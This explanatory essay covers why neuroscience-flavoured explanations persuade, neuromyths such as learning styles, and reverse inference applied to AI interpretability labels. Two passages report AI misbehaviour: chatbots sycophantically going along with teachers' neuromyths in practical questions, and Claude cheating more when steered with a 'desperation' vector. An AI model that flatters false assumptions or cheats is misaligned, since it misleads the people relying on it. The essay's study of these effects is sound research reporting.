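In a second experiment, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said the two were equal. They picked the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain and in 72.0% when both did. When only the bad one mentioned the brain, the figure fell to 51.7%. Some participants recognised that the added material didn't improve the explanation, and one objected that naming the frontal lobe "just states where the processing is occurring". But in 84% of the written reasons that mentioned the brain, participants counted it in the explanation's favour.

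### Brain pictures

People often confuse Weisberg's result, which came from experiments that used only text, with a claim about brain images. Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers found articles about brain research more credible when a picture of brain activity accompanied them.

Later experiments found that brain images add much less to an article's persuasiveness than first reported. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, had wanted to build on the original finding but had difficulty reproducing it. They then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using one of the original study's news articles, which was about detecting criminals with brain scans. Participants read the article with or without a brain image, then rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed that brain imaging could work as a lie detector. When the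 team combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study alone.

Michael and colleagues also repeated the text experiment five times to check whether the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience. In these experiments and the 2008 data combined, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. Scepticism was therefore unlikely to be the reason the pictures had failed.

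The article about criminals already discussed brain scans, so the picture may have had little to add. The same limit applies to an experiment by Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in which irrelevant neuroscience text made both good and circular explanations more appealing, and adding brain scans to the text had no further effect. Pictures therefore seem to add little to words about the brain, though they may still persuade in other cases. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah reached a similar view from their own experiments. Hook told Munoz, of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that neuroscience may be especially persuasive, but not necessarily because of brain images.

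The claim about pictures spread much further than its evidence justified. Michael and colleagues found an education journal stating that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe what they read, a result McCabe and Castel had never reported.

### The size of the effect

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants, including some on mock juries. They expressed the effect as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

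*g* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s*

where *M*₁ is the average rating with neuroscience, *M*₀ is the average without it and *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. The pooled value was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a random reader of the neuroscience version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

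Results varied widely between experiments. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect of a new study would fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72, so in some settings mentioning neuroscience may make an explanation less persuasive. Bennett and McLaughlin also found signs of publication bias, which would make the average effect too high.

Much of the variation depended on what the experimenters asked. When participants rated their satisfaction or understanding, *g* was 0.28 with outliers removed. When they rated how convincing the material was or whether they agreed with it, *g* was only 0.09, which corresponds to a 53% chance instead of 57%. Mentioning the brain can therefore make an explanation more satisfying to people while hardly making them more likely to accept its conclusion.

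This makes it harder to blame seductive allure when people adopt unvalidated practices, since adopting a practice requires some belief that it works. But even an explanation that changes no one's mind may do harm, if it satisfies people enough that they don't test a habit they already have, such as encouraging a coding agent. One experiment that Weisberg and colleagues discuss in their 2015 paper found that neuroscience raised ratings only when a study's conclusions agreed with what participants already believed. The experiment had no comparison group without neuroscience, so this result is only suggestive.

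### Who is immune

Expertise partly protects people from being persuaded by irrelevant neuroscience. Väth and colleagues tested this in an online study of 430 people, whose education ranged from no high school diploma to academic posts in neuroscience. Each person rated up to four explanations, one of each type, on a scale from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. People with less expertise gave higher ratings when an explanation included irrelevant neuroscience, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. The coefficients of the statistical model imply that the effect reached zero somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a doctorate in neuroscience. Above that level, the neuroscience lowered ratings.

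In the original 2008 study, the neuroscience helped bad explanations in particular, but Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that its effect depended on an explanation's quality. They stopped before reaching their planned 1,000 participants, so they may have missed a modest difference. They were more surprised that some experts with years in academia gave two or three points to "explanations" that merely repeated the result.

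The team also reported a classroom exercise that Julia Fischer, one of its members, had run with biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen since 2008. Each of 887 students rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the bad one's from −0.04 to 0.07. For these students, who were not neuroscientists, the irrelevant sentence mainly made a good explanation less convincing. The exercise covered only one phenomenon, and the average ratings settled into this pattern only after about 400 students had taken part, so a lecturer who tried it with one class could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

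### Rival accounts of the effect

Mentioning the brain seemed to be enough to make an explanation more persuasive. In a third experiment in their 2015 paper, Weisberg and colleagues found that technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" worked no better than plain phrases such as "brain scans".

Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, describe two kinds of reason why people find explanations of psychological phenomena more persuasive when they mention the brain. The first kind is specific to psychology or neuroscience. For example, many people may assume that the mind is separate from the brain, so they find it surprising, and therefore informative, that a thought involves brain activity. Or they may regard psychology as unscientific and welcome anything that sounds more rigorous. The second kind is a general preference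 for *reductive* explanations, which explain a thing by its smaller parts or by more basic processes.

The evidence that these explanations persuade people because they believe in a separate mind is weak. Bennett and McLaughlin concluded that differences in results between experiments had more to do with the materials and questions than with participants' traits, including this belief.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested the general preference in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They ranked six sciences from top to bottom as social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. For each phenomenon, they wrote some explanations that stayed within its own science and others that added irrelevant information from the science below. One item asked why male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that males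 defend territory and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The reductive version added that aggression goes with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones, which does not explain why the lizards treat other males as a threat.

The 259 participants rated reductive explanations 1.26 on average and the others 1.04, on a scale from −3 to +3. The difference was clearest when neuroscience was added to explanations in psychology. Reductive explanations also scored higher in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, but the difference in each science was only marginally significant. In social science, explanations that added psychology scored lower than those that did not, at 0.90 against 1.13.

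A preference for smaller parts or for prestigious sciences does not, by itself, predict that reversal. The same participants generally rated the more basic sciences as more rigorous and prestigious, and this included rating psychology above social science. Prestige may still explain why neuroscience is so persuasive, since participants rated it even above physics.

The 2018 study supports a milder version of the preference. In it, 82 people chose the research methods they thought would help answer questions from five sciences. They tended to choose methods from the same science or the one immediately below it, especially for psychology and neuroscience. This shows where people look for explanations, but it doesn't show that they accept bad ones, since measuring brain activity can be a sensible way to study behaviour.

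Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce the preference for explanations with reductive information. Their three preregistered experiments used materials and procedures similar or identical to those of the original studies. The researchers suggest that the effect may be weaker than previously thought and may be changing over time.

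The account with the best experimental support is that people assume unfamiliar terms fill gaps in an explanation. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo tested this account in nine experiments with 6,698 people. One item asked why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. The circular explanation with jargon was that charged leptons collide and release light as electromagnetic waves. The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the candy absorbs and re-emits as light.

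Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, even though it did not make them easier to understand. Adding it to complete explanations made no significant difference to satisfaction and made them harder to understand. Participants also said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon. This happened even with invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so participants could not have been relying on prior knowledge of the terms.

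Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made the writer seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations, but made only the circular ones more satisfying. Perceived expertise therefore could not by itself explain the difference.

They then tried to make the gaps visible. In one experiment, participants rated circular explanations, wrote their own explanations of the same phenomena and rated the originals again. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without. Participants also lowered their estimates of how well they could explain the phenomena that had been explained with jargon. Of the analysed explanations that participants wrote after reading jargon, only 22.3% contained any, so most people did not, and perhaps could not, use the terms that had satisfied them.

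This account predicts that irrelevant detail should mainly help bad explanations, as it did in the 2008 study, but Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that neuroscience also improved ratings of good ones. The account also does not clearly explain why plain talk of brain scans should work as well as technical terms. Perhaps readers assume that any mention of a hidden process, technical or not, fills in the missing steps.

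### Explanations of AI systems

Neurons, features and circuits are smaller parts of a model, so explanations that mention them are reductive in the same way as explanations that mention the brain, and they can leave the same kind of gap. "Polite prompts work because they make the model respond better" is circular. "Polite prompts work because they activate positive emotion features, which make the model respond better" sounds more complete, but the writer has still not shown that polite prompts activate those features or that the activation improves the answers. If Cruz and Lombrozo are right, many readers will assume from the technical phrase that both steps have been shown.

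Older experiments on AI systems suggest that people give some explanations more credit than they deserve. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype app that recommended food. Some received real explanations of its recommendations, some received "placebic" ones that conveyed no information, and some received none. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference between the two.

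Professional training does not remove the problem. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues used interviews and a survey of 197 people to study how data scientists use popular tools for explaining a model's predictions. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. This fits the narrow protection that expertise gives against irrelevant neuroscience, because someone who knows a great deal about building models may know little about a particular method for explaining them.

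In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues measured people's decisions as well as their trust. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the system did better than people or the system alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations changed what people did, whereas irrelevant neuroscience has little effect on whether people agree with a conclusion. People may accept a recommendation on a question they find hard more readily than a claim in a news article.

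These studies used explanations of individual predictions, such as highlighted words, not claims about a model's internal features. Chatbots have since made it much easier to get an explanation of anything, including chatbots themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo warn that a language model could learn from its training data that people like jargon, and include it by default. They did not test this, but if they are right, someone who asks a chatbot why a prompting trick works might get a jargon-filled answer that seems better than it is.

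### A direct test of interpretability language

An experiment could adapt the 2008 design to test whether irrelevant interpretability language makes explanations more persuasive. Participants would read a piece of advice, such as "thank the chatbot before each request", and a reason to follow it. A good reason would describe a test of whether the advice improves results, and a bad one would only restate the advice. Some participants would see the reason alone. Others would also see an irrelevant sentence about features in the model's middle layers, a plain sentence about "what happens inside the model", or filler of the same length. Interpretability researchers would first have to confirm that the added sentences didn't support the advice.

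Each participant should see only one version, because people rarely see the same advice both with and without its technical justification. The experimenters should ask participants how satisfying the reason is and, separately, whether the advice works. They should also let participants choose a prompt for a task that pays them for correct answers, since making a choice that affects their earnings is closer to adopting a practice than giving a rating is.

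The meta-analysis gives an idea of how many people this would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *g* between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *g*²

participants. If interpretability language affects satisfaction as much as neuroscience does, with *g* at 0.28, 200 people per group would be enough. If it affects belief as little as neuroscience does, with *g* at 0.09, each group would need more than 1,900. A small study could therefore find that people like the technical version better and miss a real effect on what they believe.

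To make the results more useful, the experimenters could tell some participants that a large trial had found no benefit from the advice, then check whether the sentence about features made them discount the trial. They could also ask some participants, before the ratings, to write out how thanking a chatbot would change its features and how that would improve the answer. If participants had assumed that the sentence about features explained these steps, their ratings should fall most when they try to explain the steps themselves.

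## How brain research became classroom myths

The experiments on seductive allure recorded how people rated an explanation shortly after reading it. Evidence from schools shows how people use such explanations over a longer period. For about half a century, authors, trainers and companies have turned findings about the brain into advice for teachers. Researchers have since measured how many teachers believe the advice and whether it helps pupils learn.

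A *neuromyth* is a false belief about learning that people defend by citing brain research. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew attention to such beliefs in 2002. *Neuromyths in education* (Dekker, Lee and colleagues, 2012) quotes the OECD's definition, under which a neuromyth comes from "a misunderstanding, a misreading, or a misquoting of facts scientifically established" and helps to make a case for using brain research in education.

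A neuromyth starts from a real finding and leads to a practice through at least one false assumption. The belief that the brain shuts down during sleep is just a factual error, not a neuromyth. A sound practice with a poor explanation, such as batch normalisation, isn't a neuromyth either. In classrooms, forming mental pictures may help pupils learn, although some guides for teachers wrongly credit this to a neglected right half of the brain. The technique would be just as useful without that explanation.

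### From split brains to left-brained pupils

In the 1860s, researchers discovered that speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere of the brain. According to *Left Brain, Right Brain* (Corballis, 2014), people came to regard that hemisphere as dominant. Later evidence that the right hemisphere was more specialised for perception and emotion led to speculation about how the two complement each other. Interest faded, then revived in the 1960s, when Roger Sperry and others studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connections between the hemispheres to control severe epilepsy.

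Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, describes patients who could name an object that appeared on their right, because the left hemisphere received the image. When the object appeared on their left, they seemed unaware of it but could still pick it out with the left hand. One patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but did not know why.

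Popular accounts left out the surgery and turned a difference between particular tasks into a difference between styles of thought, with a logical left hemisphere and a creative right one. Corballis cites Betty Edwards's *Drawing on the Right Side of the Brain*, first published in 1979, as an example. Brain imaging shows that creative thought activates a widespread network that favours neither side.

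Next came the idea that one hemisphere dominates in each person, making some people "left-brained" and others "right-brained". If so, people with one strongly left-sided brain connection should tend to have others throughout the left hemisphere. Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) looked for this pattern in *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, using scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. They identified 20 hubs, 9 on the left and 11 on the right, with many connections that were stronger on one side than on the other. People with one strongly one-sided connection tended to have another only when the two shared a hub. Participants were scanned at rest, so the study cannot rule out every difference during a lesson, but it gives no support for sorting people into two types.

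Advice for teachers was added last, in books such as David Sousa's *How the Brain Learns*. The book describes schools as left-hemisphere places where girls feel more comfortable than boys, and it recommends mental imagery as a way to involve the right hemisphere. In 1999 John Bruer, the president of a research foundation, compared this advice with the laboratory evidence. His article *In Search of Brain-Based Education* explains that generating mental images depends on the left hemisphere. In one experiment, split-brain patients saw a lower-case letter and had to picture its capital to say whether it had any curved lines. They answered perfectly when the left hemisphere saw the letter and made many mistakes when the right one did.

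Even spatial reasoning is too broad a skill to assign to one side of the brain. Judging whether one object is above another relies on a system in the left hemisphere, while judging whether two objects are more than a foot apart relies on one in the right.

Renate and Geoffrey Caine, whom Bruer also criticises, rejected the simple division between the brain's hemispheres and stressed that both take part in everything. They cited this as support for cooperative learning and for whole-language instruction, an approach to teaching reading. As with the emotion vectors, people could use the same research to support quite different advice. Bruer replied that schools should judge such methods by their effect on what pupils learn, and that brain science offered no evidence for or against them.

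### From sensory areas to learning styles

According to the theory of *learning styles*, pupils learn better when taught through their preferred sense. Dekker and colleagues trace the theory to the valid finding that different parts of the brain process sights, sounds and bodily sensations. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* (2021) calls this finding the myth's "kernel of truth".

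Every healthy brain has these areas, so they give no reason to expect pupils to differ. The myth adds that each person has one dominant sense, and it leaves out the dense connections that carry information from one sense to another.

People have preferences about how they receive information. Questionnaires such as VARK (visual, auditory, read/write and kinaesthetic) ask about these preferences and label each person accordingly. The labels describe what pupils like, but people began to treat them as claims about how pupils learn best. Teachers then taught each group differently, and companies encouraged this by selling programmes they called "brain-based".

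This account may overstate the role of brain research. *Is it really a neuromyth?*, a meta-analysis by Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), cites a history that traces the visual, auditory and kinaesthetic types back to 1921. If the types came first, the finding about sensory areas may have been used to justify a classroom idea that already existed.

### Bruer's bridge

Bruer had made his general case two years earlier, in *Education and the Brain: A Bridge Too Far*. Education Week (1997) reported his complaint that the argument from neuroscience to education was "rhetorically appealing" but went beyond the science. Horvath and Donoghue (2016) set out his reasoning in *A Bridge Too Far – Revisited*.

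One popular argument held that because connections between brain cells grow rapidly in early childhood, teachers had to provide certain experiences before a critical period ended around age ten. Bruer answered that the evidence for critical periods came from basic sensory and motor systems, such as vision, not from skills such as reading or arithmetic. Another argument relied on evidence that "enriched" environments reduce the later loss of connections. Bruer pointed out that any environment with something new in it counts as enriched, and that adults show a similar effect. The advice therefore amounted to little more than not depriving pupils of new experiences.

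He proposed connecting neuroscience to teaching in two stages, with cognitive psychology in between. Neuroscientists can chart how connections grow in a child's brain, but a teacher cannot plan an arithmetic lesson from that chart. Psychologists' findings about how children come to understand numbers are more useful, because a teacher can use them to predict what a child is likely to find difficult next.

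Bruer suggested that a direct bridge from brain research to the classroom might become possible as knowledge grew. Horvath and Donoghue argue that this will never be possible for what they call *prescriptive* uses, which tell a teacher what to do. They accept other uses, including *conceptual* ones, in which brain research helps teachers understand why a lesson works without changing the lesson. They argue that each level of organisation, from cells up to populations, has new properties that nobody can predict from the level below. One of their examples is measles, which biologists study differently at each level.

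Measles is also a good counterexample, because researchers worked on the virus itself to make a vaccine that protects whole populations. But they still had to give the vaccine to children and compare infections to know that it worked. It is easier to defend a weaker version of the argument, that research at a lower level can suggest a practice but cannot replace a test of it.

Critics such as Bowers (2016), in *The Practical and Principled Problems with Educational Neuroscience*, regard psychology as sufficient. *Annual Research Review* (2018) replies that psychologists also infer hidden mechanisms, such as a working memory with "limited capacity", and have often modelled them on the technology of their day, including steam engines and telephone exchanges. This is a fair warning about psychological theories, but it does not weaken the case for testing a teaching method on pupils.

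### How many teachers believe neuromyths

Dekker and colleagues surveyed 242 teachers in 2012, 137 from Dorset in England and 105 from the area around Amsterdam. Nearly all were interested in the brain's role in learning. On average, they believed 49% of the 15 neuromyths in the survey.

Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, adapted the survey for the United States. Their online sample had 598 educators, 234 people who had taken many university courses related to neuroscience, and 3,045 other members of the public. They based their main score on seven neuromyths that people tended to believe or reject together. The public accepted 68% of these, educators 56% and the neuroscience group 46%.

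| Percentage who accepted the statement | UK teachers (Dekker) | Dutch teachers (Dekker) | US public (Macdonald) | US educators (Macdonald) | US neuroscience group (Macdonald) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learn better in their preferred learning style | 93 | 96 | 93 | 76 | 78 |
| Being left-brained or right-brained helps explain differences between learners | 91 | 86 | 64 | 49 | 32 |
| Short coordination exercises help integrate the two hemispheres | 88 | 82 | 90 | 89 | 81 |
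| Sugary drinks or snacks make children less attentive | 57 | 55 | 59 | 50 | 39 |
| We use only 10% of our brains | 48 | 46 | 36 | 33 | 14 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The European teachers could answer "do not know", while the Americans had to choose true or false. The American volunteers were also unusually well educated, so Macdonald and colleagues expect a representative sample to do worse.

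Some of the statements may not reliably measure belief in myths. Macdonald and colleagues left the statement about coordination exercises out of their main score because so many of the neuroscience group accepted it that they suspected its wording was confusing. They also dropped two of the original survey's statements, on caffeine and fatty acids, because the evidence was too complicated or too mixed for a true-or-false answer.

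Later surveys in other countries had similar results. In most of them, teachers accepted between 40 and 60% of neuromyths, according to a systematic review that Richter, Spitzer and colleagues summarise in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (2025). Teachers also act on some of these beliefs. Macdonald and colleagues cite a survey of 1,200 educators in the United Kingdom in which 76% said they were using learning styles in their teaching and 18% said they were using left-brain and right-brain learning.

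In the 2012 survey, teachers who answered more of the general questions about the brain correctly were slightly more likely to believe neuromyths. Teachers interested in the brain may come across more misinformation, or those who believe the myths may read more about the brain. Richter and colleagues list several studies that found the same pattern among working teachers, although studies of trainees tend to find the opposite.

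Extensive study of neuroscience seems to help somewhat. In the American survey, educators who had taken many neuroscience courses accepted about 1.3 fewer of the seven neuromyths than those who had taken none. But the neuroscience group was no better than educators at rejecting learning styles. Macdonald and colleagues suggest that a student can learn how connections between brain cells change during learning without hearing about research on teaching methods. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* (2018) reports that students who took such a course learned more about the brain but believed neuromyths as much as before.

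### Tests of matching lessons to learning styles

In 2008, Harold Pashler and colleagues set out what would count as evidence for learning styles. Researchers must sort learners into at least two styles, assign them at random to at least two teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. Each group must then do best with the method that matches its style. If *y*(*s*, *m*) is the average score of learners with style *s* under method *m*, the theory requires both

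*y*(visual, text) > *y*(visual, audio)

and

*y*(auditory, audio) > *y*(auditory, text).

This pattern is called a *crossover interaction*. Without it, one teaching method works at least as well as the alternative for every pupil, so a school gains nothing by sorting them. Pashler and colleagues concluded that existing research contained too little evidence of this pattern to justify using learning styles in schools.

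Many later papers on learning styles did not test whether matching teaching to a student's style improves learning. *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education* (2015) examined 109 recent papers and found that 89% reached a favourable conclusion, although only one described such a test. A teacher who searched the literature would therefore have found plenty of apparent support. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* (2018) pooled studies that did compare matched with unmatched teaching and found no overall improvement from matching.

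In a 2024 meta-analysis, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and calculated an average benefit from matching instruction to learning styles of about 0.3 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.57. Judged by that average alone, calling learning styles a myth would be too harsh.

But an average benefit can appear even when matching is the wrong policy. In one of the studies, 140 college students learned grammar online from either narration or on-screen text. Matching the format to the label raised the scores of students labelled visual by 1.20 standard deviations and lowered those of students labelled auditory by 0.74. The simple average is a gain of 0.23, yet both groups did better with text, so the best policy would have been to give everyone text.

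Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found the required crossover, in which both groups did better with matched teaching, in 11 of 42 comparisons, or 26%. They counted differences of any size. If matching did nothing and each group's result were a coin toss, both would favour matching 25% of the time. This benchmark is rough, because the two groups' results are not independent when one method is better for everyone, but 26% is still weak support for the theory.

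Study quality is another problem. Only five of the 21 studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, and most of the studies with a crossover did not. Most of the 21 left out people without a clear style. One kept 34 schoolchildren and excluded 73, although a teacher would have to teach all 107. Results also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any single case. Based on the reported variance, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.5 to 2.2.

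Students' expectations may account for some of the benefit of matching lessons to learning styles. In an experiment that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe, researchers gave students a learning-styles test and then reported a false result to them. The students did better when the material matched the false result, but matching it to their actual result made no difference. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis asked participants about their preferences shortly before the lesson, so similar expectations could have affected how those participants performed.

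Other changes to lessons help pupils as much or more, without sorting them by learning style. Having pupils listen to an explanation while they look at a diagram, rather than read it beside the diagram, has an average benefit of 0.70. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger conclude that the gains from learning styles are too small and infrequent to justify widespread use.

### Whether neuromyths do harm

In 2018, Horvath, Donoghue and three colleagues questioned whether neuromyths make teaching worse, as people who write about them usually assume. *On the irrelevance of neuromyths to teacher effectiveness* compared award-winning teachers with others. In 2021, Krammer, Vogel and Grabner compared trainee teachers' belief in neuromyths with their academic achievement, and stated in their title that such belief "makes neither a bad nor good student-teacher".

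These comparisons count against the idea that believing neuromyths is a sign of a bad teacher. They are weaker evidence about the practices, because awards and trainees' grades do not directly measure what pupils learn. It is also hard to compare believers with non-believers when nearly all teachers hold the belief. If 95 of 100 teachers believe in learning styles, only five do not. Macdonald and colleagues could not measure pupils' results either, and in 2017 they knew of no study of how teachers' belief in neuromyths affects their attitudes to pupils' learning.

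Some neuromyths may do good by accident. Macdonald and colleagues note that many teachers present the same material to the whole class in several ways instead of sorting pupils by style. That gives pupils useful repetition. A campaign against learning styles could discourage this habit unless it explained how it differs from sorting pupils by style.

The danger is clearer with the belief, accepted by 59% of the American educators, that seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia. Young children learning to read often reverse letters whether or not they have dyslexia, and the main difficulty in dyslexia is with the sounds of language. Macdonald and colleagues mention reports from clinics that parents and teachers had delayed seeking help for struggling readers who did not reverse letters. These reports are anecdotal, but they describe a specific way the belief could hurt a child.

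Researchers usually reply to the evidence on teachers by saying that neuromyths waste time and money. Matching lessons to learning styles requires assessing each pupil and preparing at least two versions of the material. Even if pupils learn just as much as before, teachers could have spent that time on something that works. None of these researchers estimates how much is wasted, and the amount must vary a great deal, since a teacher who believes that we use only 10% of our brains may never act on that belief.

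### Chatbots and neuromyths

Teachers increasingly plan lessons with chatbots, which could correct neuromyths or pass them on. Richter and colleagues tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 neuromyths. They first asked whether each statement was correct. They then wrote questions that assumed the neuromyth was true, such as a request for resources to help "my visual learners", and checked whether the chatbot pointed out the mistake. They asked each chatbot each version 14 times.

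| Version of the question | Errors, from best to worst chatbot |
|---|---|
| Direct question about the statement | 26–27% |
| Practical question that assumes the neuromyth | 51–66% |
| Practical question with a request for scientific evidence | 36–64% |
| Practical question with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

The chatbots did better than most samples of teachers on the direct questions, but they often went along with the same neuromyths in practical questions. Asking them for scientific evidence helped much less than asking them to correct unsupported assumptions. Sycophancy is a likely reason they went along with the myths, although the researchers did not test for causes.

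Some of the errors may be disputable. All three chatbots consistently accepted the statement that motor coordination exercises can improve literacy. Macdonald and colleagues had left that statement out of their main score because its wording might confuse people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result suggests a similar risk when people ask chatbots for advice about AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to write the most encouraging prompt for a coding agent has already assumed that encouragement works, and the chatbot may not question that assumption.

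### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The advice to be nice to chatbots developed in much the same way as these neuromyths. Other people added bridging assumptions to a real discovery and used it to support a habit that some programmers, and perhaps some teachers, already had. Research on how models respond to different prompts is the AI counterpart of Bruer's middle stage. As in education, this research is more useful for deciding what to do than a description of the internal parts.

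However, the evidence from inside AI models is often stronger. Researchers can steer a model's emotion vectors and observe how its behavior changes, while the discovery of separate sensory areas in the brain involved no comparable experiment on learning. Advice about AI can therefore have good evidence that an internal feature causes a behavior, but no evidence that the finding carries over to the recommended practice or that the practice does more good than harm. Learning styles lacked all three kinds of evidence.

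Practices are also much easier to test on models. In a school, researchers can compare different pupils, who may have differed from the start, or teach the same pupils in two ways, but then the first lesson may affect the second. With an AI model, they can give two identical copies the same question with different prompts, and neither attempt affects the other. They can also alter the activations in only one copy. The 21 studies of learning styles had 1,712 participants in total, while the Wharton team's comparison of "please" with "I order you" drew on 79,200 answers.

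The 79,200 answers came from only two models, whereas the 1,712 participants were all different learners. Models also change much faster than children do. A good trial of a teaching method can stay useful for decades, but a test of a prompt may not apply to the next model, as the contrasting steering results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview suggest.

People who recommend a prompt therefore need to repeat their tests, but this is feasible. Few schools could run a proper trial of learning styles before adopting them, but one person can compare two prompts on a few hundred short questions in an afternoon. Tests on long agent tasks cost more, though they also require no classrooms or teaching time.

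## Reading a concept off a pattern of activity

People who use a finding about a model's insides to justify a practice usually start from a label. Researchers find a pattern of activity and name it "desperation" or "uncertainty", and other people then reason about desperation or uncertainty rather than the pattern itself. Brain researchers have argued for two decades about when such names are justified for patterns of brain activity. Interpretability researchers now face the same question, with better tools for answering it but far more patterns to choose from.

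### Reverse inference

*Reverse inference* means concluding that a mental state or concept is present because a pattern associated with it is active. In brain-imaging experiments, researchers normally give people a task that calls on some mental process and record which areas respond. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of papers that then reasoned backwards from the active areas to the mental process. In one of his examples, researchers found that the striatum, an area linked to reward, was more active in rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

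That conclusion would be certain only if the striatum were active during reward and at no other time. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article on the law and ethics of such inferences, takes a strict line on anxiety: a brain pattern shows that someone is anxious only if it is specific to anxiety. Poldrack treats the matter as one of degree and measures it with Bayes' rule:

P(*C* | *A*) = P(*A* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*A* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*A* | not *C*) P(not *C*)]

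Here *C* means that the concept or process is engaged and *A* means that the pattern is active. P(*C*) is the *prior*, the probability of *C* before anyone looks at the pattern.

As an invented example, suppose that desperation drives the assistant's own behaviour in 100 of 1,000 cases. A "desperation" pattern is active in 80% of those cases (80) and in 20% of the others (180). Desperation therefore drives the behaviour in 80 of the 260 cases where the pattern is active, or about 31%. Finding the pattern active roughly triples the probability of desperation, but another explanation is still more likely.

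Reducing the 20% can raise the answer much more than increasing the 80% can. If the pattern caught every case of desperation instead of 80%, the answer would rise only to 36%. If it were active in 2% of the other cases instead of 20%, the answer would rise to 82%. Yet researchers who validate a label usually focus on whether the pattern appears when the concept does.

The false-alarm rate for emotion vectors could easily be high. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, including a user's or a fictional character's. A "desperate" vector might be active because Claude is comforting someone who has lost their job, or because it is writing a story about a shipwreck. Steering Claude with the vector made it cheat more, but this doesn't rule out a high false-alarm rate, because a pattern can cause cheating when researchers add it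 and still usually be active for other reasons.

Poldrack estimated the two rates for the inference from activity in Broca's area to language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. A region in Broca's area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. Seeing the activity should therefore raise an even chance that a task involved language to 69%. Smaller regions were more informative. Activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide would raise an even chance to about 82%, and activity in one 40 millimetres wide to only 63%.

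His estimate depended on which experiments people had happened to run and how the database had classified them. Interpretability researchers can do better, because they can run a model on as many texts as they like and count how often a pattern is active without the concept. They still need an independent way to decide whether the concept is present. Deciding this is fairly easy for the Golden Gate Bridge and very hard for "the assistant's behaviour is driven by desperation".

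### The dead salmon

Sometimes the pattern itself arises by chance. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each of the scan's 8,064 voxels (small cubes) for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of *p* < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

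A threshold of 0.001 lets through one test in a thousand by chance, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴

which is more than 99.9%. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, so false positives also tend to clump together and look like a real region. When the team corrected for the number of tests, using two standard methods, no voxels remained. None appeared even when they relaxed the corrected thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25.

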